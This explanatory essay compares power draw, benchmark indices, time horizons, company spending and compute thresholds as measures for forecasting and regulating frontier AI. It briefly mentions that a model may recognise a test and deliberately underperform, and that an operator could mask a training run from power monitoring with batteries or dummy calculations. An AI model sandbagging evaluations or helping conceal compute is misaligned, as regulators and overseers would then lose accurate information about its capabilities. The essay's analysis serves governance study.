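The best argument for measuring power is that a large data centre is hard to hide. It needs equipment to remove heat and either a grid connection or its own generators, and an electricity company has to meter its supply to bill for it. An outsider can therefore learn about a site's power without access to models or code. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

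Power also limits how many operations a site can perform in a given time. With chips like those in the example, a site that supplies its chips with 100 megawatts could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, while a one-megawatt site would need nearly six years. An inspector could therefore rule out a run of that size at the smaller site without going inside. Chips on the late-2026 trend would cut the smaller site's time to about two years, so the inspector needs to know roughly which chips the site has. A developer could also split the work among several small sites.

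Total electricity statistics are much less informative. Condon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. A run that used 49 gigawatt-hours would be about 0.01% of that.

Even at a single site, the meter records how much electricity the chips use, not what they are computing. At the same chip utilisation, the energy for 10^26 FLOP of training could instead run Llama 3.1 405B for its users until it had processed about 120 trillion tokens. Detailed readings might offer some clues. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3.1, thousands of chips sometimes paused or restarted together, changing the site's power use by tens of megawatts. But an operator trying to hide a training run could smooth out such swings with batteries or dummy calculations. Proposed agreements that limit data-centre capacity would avoid the need to tell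 training from inference, but they would restrict both.

Electricity use also doesn't measure how good an algorithm is. On the same chips, Gopher and Chinchilla would have used almost the same amount of electricity, although Chinchilla was clearly the better model. Over time, this problem grows faster for energy than for operation counts, because chips improve as well as algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient, each gigawatt-hour yields 4.2 times as much effective compute every year. After three years, a site using the same amount of electricity could train a model with about 74 times the effective compute.

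## The case for measuring capabilities or companies instead

Operation counts and electricity meters both measure what a developer puts into a model. Some researchers would rather measure what the finished model can do. Others would have the law pick out the companies that build the strongest models and regulate everything those companies do.

### Putting different tests on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for a few years at most. Early language models could not answer any FrontierMath questions, while recent ones get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. To compare models from different years, a forecaster has to combine several tests. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the method that Ho and colleagues also used to estimate algorithmic progress.

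The method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then predicts that the model's score on the benchmark will be

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is steep, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability, as they would if all the questions were about equally hard.

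Suppose three models have taken two tests between them. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model B's 88% on the easy test gives it an ability of 2, because σ(2) = 0.88. Its 27% on the hard test means that test's difficulty is 3, because σ(2 − 3) = 0.27. Model C's 73% on the hard test then gives it an ability of 4. Models A and C have no test in common, but B's two scores connect them, and the formula predicts that C would get 98% on the easy test.

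The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and Model C's ability only 3. These few scores aren't enough to determine the slope, so the real calculation needs many models for each benchmark. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

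Someone also has to choose the zero point and the unit, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On its published scale, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Chinchilla has 111 and Gopher 104, although DeepMind trained them with almost the same number of operations. Scores for such old models are imprecise, though, and these two error ranges overlap a lot.

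### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon has a unit that is easier to picture: the time a task takes a skilled person. METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time people needed. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, regardless of how long the model runs.

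Suppose a model completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 27% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, but nobody could rely on it to complete four-hour tasks. On a curve fitted to these figures, it reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

Ho and colleagues found that the two measures agree fairly well. For the models they could compare, ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their formula is

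time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, with an ability of 1.60, and about three hours for GPT-5, with 2.65.

According to Epoch AI, growth in the best ECI score also sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Regulators have reason to be careful with such findings. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

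### What the scores leave out

A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. In the example above, raising a model's ability from 4 to 5 would raise its score on the easy test only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the difference. Adding harder tests helps, but few models have scored highly on the newest ones, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate how hard those tests are. METR has also run short of difficult tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

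Missing scores can bias the index, because it gives each model a single number even if the model is strong in some subjects and weak in others. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If Epoch AI had only their coding scores, it would overrate them. The choice of tests also affects the index, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

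Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget raised the best models' 80% time horizon from 2 hours to 14. Epoch AI lists the reasoning setting next to many models' names, but some of its scores come from outside sources that used different tools and instructions.

Finally, few benchmarks closely resemble a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*, even though Fable and Astra had the highest scores on the index. A regulator may also care more about one dangerous skill than about general ability, and Epoch AI now has a separate index for hacking.

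### Regulating the developer

A law triggered by test results would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise this problem and propose basing the trigger on the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

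Proponents of measuring companies argue that many risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Hundreds of small models, each trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold, might together perform as well as one large model. A company might also own a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the danger would come from using them together.

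Regulating the company also avoids the question of when an altered model becomes a new one. Developers constantly retrain and combine their models, so a rule that applied to each new model would have to define precisely what counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead regularly report any major new abilities it finds in its systems.

American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, but it approves medicines one at a time. A medicine normally stays the same after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because a model's safety depends on how its developer guards, monitors and updates it.

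A company's annual budget is also simpler to define than a model's training compute. It includes failed runs and abandoned experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if these were excluded, developers could use them to keep much of their work out of the count. A lawmaker would not have to decide whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training, or whether a model built on an algorithm that another AI discovered should inherit that AI's legal status.

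### Revenue or research spending?

Revenue is the easiest quantity to check, since accountants already audit it, and some state laws use a threshold of $500 million a year. But a well-funded start-up could train a powerful model before selling anything, and a large company might make nearly all its money from products other than AI.

Research spending is closer to what regulators care about, but a fixed spending threshold can go out of date quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $1 billion threshold might have missed Anthropic in 2023, when Claude 2 was one of the strongest models available. By late 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 billion on compute about every nine days.

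Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates from lawmakers than one based on models, because the group of leading companies changes slowly. The group may be stable, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the dollar amount would need frequent updates. A more recent proposal, published by Lawfare, would bind all frontier developers to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, but it would still require a way to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

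### Where a company's compute goes

Total spending doesn't distinguish a company that mostly serves customers from one that mostly builds stronger models. In September 2026, a few days after its chief executive called for slower AI development, Anthropic published figures that begin to show the difference. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research the company's AI does, how well people and monitors oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute.

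Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August but did none of it fully autonomously. During one week in July, safety research used 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute for the part led by AI.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Total compute may be easy to verify, but its division among categories depends on how the company labels its work. Park notes that outsiders would need the definition of each category and would need to be able to repeat the sorting on a random sample of jobs. A single week may also be unrepresentative.

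Investors got a broader breakdown in October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives outside estimates of the split for five leading developers, but such estimates can't show what each computing job was for.

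The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, wants companies to publish such figures regularly and have them audited. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this would work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it used.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they help build more capable models. Work that helps with both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
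3. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

Companies would then move compute away from capabilities work. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an example, in which the rounded figures don't add up to exactly 100%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
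| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They suggest an even lower cap of 15% on capabilities work. They roughly estimate that starting this cap in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They aren't confident in the plan's details.

Limiting the share of compute a company uses for capabilities work does not limit the amount it uses. If a company cuts capabilities work from 64% to 15% of its compute but its total compute then grows fourfold, capabilities work will use 60% of the original total, almost as much as before. At the rate Anthropic's spending has grown, a fourfold increase would take about a year.

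The cap could still slow research considerably in the meantime. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour stayed the same, cutting R&D compute from 64% to 15% of the total would reduce the pace by about half. The fall could be larger, because AI systems that do research also need compute to run. But the estimate depends on assumed exponents, and companies might respond by choosing their experiments more carefully.

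Even a thorough audit may leave the public with little to check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data to analyse and let it interview employees from mid-August to late October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but without that evidence readers have to trust its judgment.

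### Late tests and small firms

Final test scores come too late for duties that start during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Developers can test unfinished versions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think a model's abilities are hardest to establish at that stage. Rules for companies avoid this delay because a planned budget can trigger them before training begins.

A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. The tester may have given it too few tokens or the wrong tools, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately performed below its ability. Repeating tests with larger token budgets, including after release, reduces the first risk but is less effective against the second.

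The company approach could also miss a dangerous model built or obtained by a firm too small to meet the trigger. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Dangerous skills also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch's hacking index.

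Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer for risky models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, because their models may pose new kinds of danger, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They are less worried about a large company hiding its spending in subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would probably be obvious.

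Another option is a mixed trigger, which would cover any company that spends enough on research or has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This would catch a small firm that obtained a lot of compute. It would still miss a firm that cheaply trained a strong model on the outputs of a rival's model, and a regulator would probably have to test the new model to find out how capable it was.

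## Which measures predict what models can do

Long-range forecasts of AI started from training compute because chip prices and budgets change fairly steadily. More recent work has compared training compute with release dates, loss and test scores as predictors of what models can do.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when developers would be able to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, then lowered the estimate for each later year to allow for algorithmic progress. The forecast date was the year when a developer could afford that many FLOP.

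Nobody knew how many FLOP to start from, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. If a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds. Evolution took something like 10^41 FLOP, counting the computation in every nervous system along the way. Cotra gave most weight to figures between these two, for a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the 30-year figure, and the model didn't transform the economy, so Cotra was right not to rely much on that lowest estimate.

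Cotra's result for the neural network depended heavily on how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs a company might wait months. Training compute grows in proportion to this time in Cotra's calculation, so feedback every 1,000 seconds instead of every second raises the requirement a thousandfold, or by about ten doublings.

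Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years. If the requirement and the price of a FLOP both halve every 2.5 years, adding ten doublings to the requirement delays the forecast by about 12 years. If the requirement instead halves every eight months, as researchers later estimated for language models, the delay is about five years.

In 2022, Cotra moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2040, having lowered the bar to AI that can automate AI research and come to think that training with quick feedback would probably be enough. Some newer forecasts focus on automated research from the start. METR's *Notes* list a February 2026 forecast by Thomas Kwa that has only eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Nobody can yet check these forecasts against the event, whereas forecasts of benchmark scores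 can be proved wrong within months.

### A backtest of six methods

In a backtest, a forecaster uses only older data to predict later results that are already known. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a backtest on 38 language models and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions.

They compared two inputs, training compute and release date. The simplest methods predict a benchmark score directly from one of these with an S-shaped curve:

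score = σ(a × input + b)

The other methods first predict a model's general ability with a straight line, then predict the benchmark score from that ability with an S-shaped curve. Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of ability. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Each of the two inputs can predict the benchmark score directly or through either measure of ability, which gives six methods.

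The compute figures include only pretraining. The researchers adjusted them for how developers had divided compute between model size and training data, replacing each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla scaling law. Without this adjustment, the compute figure for a small model trained on a lot of extra text would make the model look more advanced than it is.

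The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. They measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large mistakes extra weight.

The first test measured how well each measure predicts a model's benchmark score when the measure's value for that model is already known. PC-1 had an error of 6.8 percentage points, Elo 8.0, training compute 10.2 and release date 14.6. To keep the test fair, PC-1 excluded the benchmark being predicted.

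The full methods were then tested only on frontier models. A model counts as frontier if no model with a lower input value, such as an earlier release date, scored higher.

| Route to the benchmark score | Error starting from training compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

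Release date is the worst of the four measures for models in general but gives the best forecasts for frontier models. Companies release small and large models in the same month, so the date is a poor predictor of what an ordinary model can do. The best model at a given time usually benefits from both more compute and better algorithms, and the date is a rough proxy for both.

The evidence for preferring the date is still limited, because there are few frontier models and some test periods were as short as two months. The set of frontier models also depends on the input, so the two columns may not cover the same models.

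### How the forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. This method came second in the backtest, but it doesn't require training compute, which companies no longer publish for most leading models. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing real software bugs, Cybench on hacking challenges, and RE-Bench on AI research engineering, where a score of 1 equals the human expert baseline.

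The forecasts distinguish a basic agent from the best publicly known one. The basic agent had three simple tools and could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with this agent, while the best public agent using the same model fixed 62%.

| Benchmark | Basic agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Date of a very high score | 95% interval |
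|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates in the first two rows are for the best agent, and the date for RE-Bench is for the basic one.

The SWE-bench forecast was good. It predicted 87% for January 2026, which was a few points too high given that Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It predicted 90% for March 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% that April.

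The Cybench forecast was probably too low. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all the challenges it tried with 30 attempts at each. Repeated attempts make this an unequal comparison, but Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored gains from inference compute and might be too conservative. The RE-Bench forecast is hard to prove wrong because its interval covers almost eight years.

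A correct forecast of a benchmark score can still mislead people about what models can do at work. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

### Equal loss, different scores

Loss has predicted performance well for models that have had only pretraining. In experiments published in 2022, the loss of language models of different sizes strongly predicted their results on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. Models with the same loss behaved similarly even if one was much larger, so loss was a better predictor than size or training compute.

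Reinforcement learning has weakened this link. The table combines loss figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and from Epoch AI's public version. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
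|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. From the losses alone, a forecaster would have expected the three Claude models to be equally capable, but their scores rose by more than 10 points in eight months. GPT-4.5 also has a lower loss than o3, but o3 scored about 10 points higher. Epoch AI's error ranges for the two models do not overlap, so the gap is too large to be noise.

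In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A forecaster could use a low loss as evidence that a model will be at least fairly capable. A high loss is much weaker evidence that a model will be less capable than that, because later training may improve it a great deal.

Loss does better when a company's models are close together in time and have probably had similar post-training. 机器之心 gives these figures for Anthropic's models from the second half of 2026, plus Fable 5 from June:

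| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models with lower loss have higher scores, with one exception. The unreleased August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5, a model from the following month, but also a lower score.

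The same pattern does not hold over a longer period. A straight line through the first and last rows of the table rises by about 6.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. Extending it back to a loss of 0.279 gives a score of 151. The three Claude Sonnet models with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5, so the line overestimates their scores by 10 to 21 points.

### A good fit that drifts

One way to deal with this is to include the date as well as the loss. Ivanov did so for 19 open-weight reasoning models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, that came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula is

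score = a + b × loss + c × release date

where the loss is adjusted for differences between tokenizers. It fits well, with an R² of 0.90, which means that it accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' scores. But this figure describes loss and date together, so it doesn't mean that loss alone predicts capability that well.

Capability at a fixed loss rises by an estimated 6.9 points a year (c), which is 52% of the open-weight trend. A model that reaches a given loss in 2028 should therefore score about 14 points more than one that reached it in 2026, which is about the gap between GPT-4o and o1. The 95% interval for c is 4.8 to 9.0 points a year, so the two-year difference could be about 10 to 18 points.

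A forecaster who uses this formula therefore has to predict both future losses and future drift. The formula fits the first 18 months of reasoning models well, but that doesn't show that the drift will continue at the same rate. The drift depends on how much companies improve reinforcement learning and how much inference compute they allow, and both could change quickly. Loss also tends to fall over time, so it is hard to separate the effects of loss and date with only 19 models. Ivanov found that small changes to the method hardly affected the result. Using only one company's models could change it more, though the 52% estimate stayed within the margin of error.

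Forecasts based on compute have the same problem, and there the drift is algorithmic progress. Training compute for leading language models grows roughly fivefold a year. In the formula by Ho and colleagues, that growth raises capability by 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units, and better methods add another 0.30 units a year, so drift again accounts for a little over half of the improvement.

This similarity may be a coincidence, because the two estimates cover different models and periods. Loss already includes improvements in pretraining methods, so there should be less drift at a fixed loss than at a fixed amount of compute. Testing this would require both estimates for the same models.

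### Trend breaks at different times

Improvements in loss and capability scores have also sped up at different times. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in April 2024, while the bend that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss curve came in February 2026.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used another backtest to examine the earlier change. The backtest compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. Researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

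Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the backtest cannot establish an exact growth rate.

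The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests a possible reason, that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

A trend for the whole industry can hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024 and continued since, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's scores began rising faster only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, which suggests that Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding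 agents that help with research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a late start produces one increase in the rate of improvement, while better research agents could keep increasing it.

Neither company's change in 2024 or 2025 explains why capability scores didn't start rising faster again when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's best models improved by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while their loss fell by only 0.002. They then improved more slowly, by 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though their loss fell by 0.141.

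Techkoll reports an explanation that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested on 5 December 2026. They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use many output tokens, so progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models, and both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly.

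In a simplified example, a company's index score rises 2 points in one year from better text prediction and 15 from better use of output tokens. The next year, it rises 10 points from prediction and 7 from token use. The total gain is 17 points in both years, although the contribution from text prediction has increased fivefold.

METR published this in a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and describes it only as a possible explanation. One way to test it would be to score the same models without letting them write out any reasoning. If the explanation is right, those scores should rise faster in 2026, as loss falls faster. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models with lower loss could complete more tasks without written reasoning, which is some evidence for the explanation.

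The index may also hide some of the change. Its units depend on the assumption that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, and there is no independent way to check that a step from 170 to 171 is as large as one from 130 to 131. The evidence for the 2024 acceleration has the same weakness. The acceleration appears in both the index and METR's time horizon, but this agreement would be less convincing if both measures had similar distortions.

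### Mistakes in the compute estimates

Anyone who wants to test whether compute predicts what models can do needs to know how much each model used. Outsiders usually have to estimate this from clues such as price, speed and the number of chips a company owns. According to 机器之心, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that outsiders had often overestimated the compute used to train Anthropic's models.

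Overestimating a model's compute makes its algorithms look worse than they are. If outsiders think a model used five times as much compute as it did, the formula by Ho and colleagues would attribute to compute 0.27 units of capability that came from better methods. That is about 11 months of algorithmic progress.

Errors that grow over time also distort the slope. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute improves a company's models by 20 points. If an outsider thinks the compute grew a hundredfold, each tenfold increase will seem to add only 10 points. When the company next increases its compute tenfold, the outsider's forecast will be 10 points too low.

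Even perfect figures for past training runs might not show how much compute future models will need. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP for any single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. It would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A forecaster might therefore make better predictions from a company's total research compute than from the size of its largest training run, though the backtests described here did not include this comparison.

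Release dates are appealing largely because they are public and nearly free of error. But dates do not cause progress, so a forecast based on them has to assume that investment and research will continue much as before. It cannot predict the effect of a chip shortage or a new law. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A date-based trend cannot account for such a delay, while a forecast based on compute or loss at least has an input that the delay would change.

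Trends based on release dates also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, its best released model. That gap is about five months of progress at the frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, which Ivanov attributes to Epoch AI. If companies hold back more of their best models, the public trend will slow even if progress inside the companies does not.

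### What logical depth and energy can add

Logical depth has no comparable record as a predictor, because nobody can calculate it for a trained model. The idea is still a useful warning that developers may find ways to train an equally good model with much less computation, but it can't be used to predict when they will.

Energy is more useful for forecasting compute, because power plants and grid connections take years to build. Forecasters can estimate how much compute will be available from planned power supplies and expected gains in chip efficiency. If each year the power used to train leading models keeps doubling and chips become 40% more efficient, training compute can grow about 2.8-fold annually.

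Under Ho and colleagues' formula, that growth adds 0.17 units of capability a year, and better methods add 0.30. A forecaster who knew the future power supply exactly would therefore still have to estimate nearly two thirds of the improvement in some other way.

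## Which measures could serve as legal thresholds

A measure that forecasts poorly can still be a good legal threshold if it picks out the right models or companies, which depend on the threshold's purpose. A threshold can mark a fixed level of danger, so that the law covers any model able to help with a biological weapon, however little it cost to train. Or it can mark the current frontier, so that regulators concentrate on the newest and strongest models.

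### A fixed danger or a moving frontier

In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could have served either purpose. It was twice the size of that year's largest known training run, Google's Gemini Ultra. Since then, one purpose has required a lower threshold and the other a higher one. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability, so a threshold tied to that capability has to fall at that rate. If the largest training runs grow 4× a year, a threshold that tracks them has to grow as fast.

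| Year | Line for a fixed capability | Line that follows the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

By 2026, the two lines are about 1,700 times apart. A law that leaves the number at 10^26 does neither job well.

The argument for setting a threshold at a fixed level of danger is that a criminal gets the same help from a model whether or not a better one exists. But as models that dangerous become cheaper to build, the threshold eventually covers developers with little money, who can't run a security team or pay for tests. A threshold that moves with the most advanced models keeps the number of regulated developers manageable and directs attention to models whose abilities nobody yet understands. That works only if society has learned to cope with the older abilities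 by the time they become cheap.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written after the veto of California's SB 1047, describes a dilemma in setting compute thresholds. A fixed threshold will cover start-ups as computing gets cheaper, but raising it would exempt small models that are as capable as earlier large ones. The essay cites 8-billion-parameter models that matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. It concludes that a compute threshold reasonably describes what the largest companies will train over the next couple of years but is not a lasting basis for regulation.

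### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many had taken "considerably less".

The disclosure didn't say which models were below the line or give a total for any of them. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, points out in a reply to backslashN that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. backslashN's summary doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, which European rules treat differently from each other.

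Even so, the disclosure shows that thresholds that follow past trends can end up too high. One that had risen to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP by 2026 would have been more than 60 times too high to cover these models. Raising the European threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues have recommended, would also have excluded most of them. A moving threshold therefore has to follow the amount of compute leading developers actually use, which they rarely publish.

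Anthropic itself favours a lower number. In October 2026, news reports described a bill that the company had drafted for Congress, and Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) traced its contents to a policy framework from June. That framework is public. In it, Anthropic (2026) recommends regulating only developers that meet two conditions:

- They develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
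- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay published with the framework, gives the same figures. Anthropic acknowledges in the framework that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. So it starts with a compute threshold low enough to include its own recent models, and relies on the financial test to keep small firms out.

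### How many models would a line catch?

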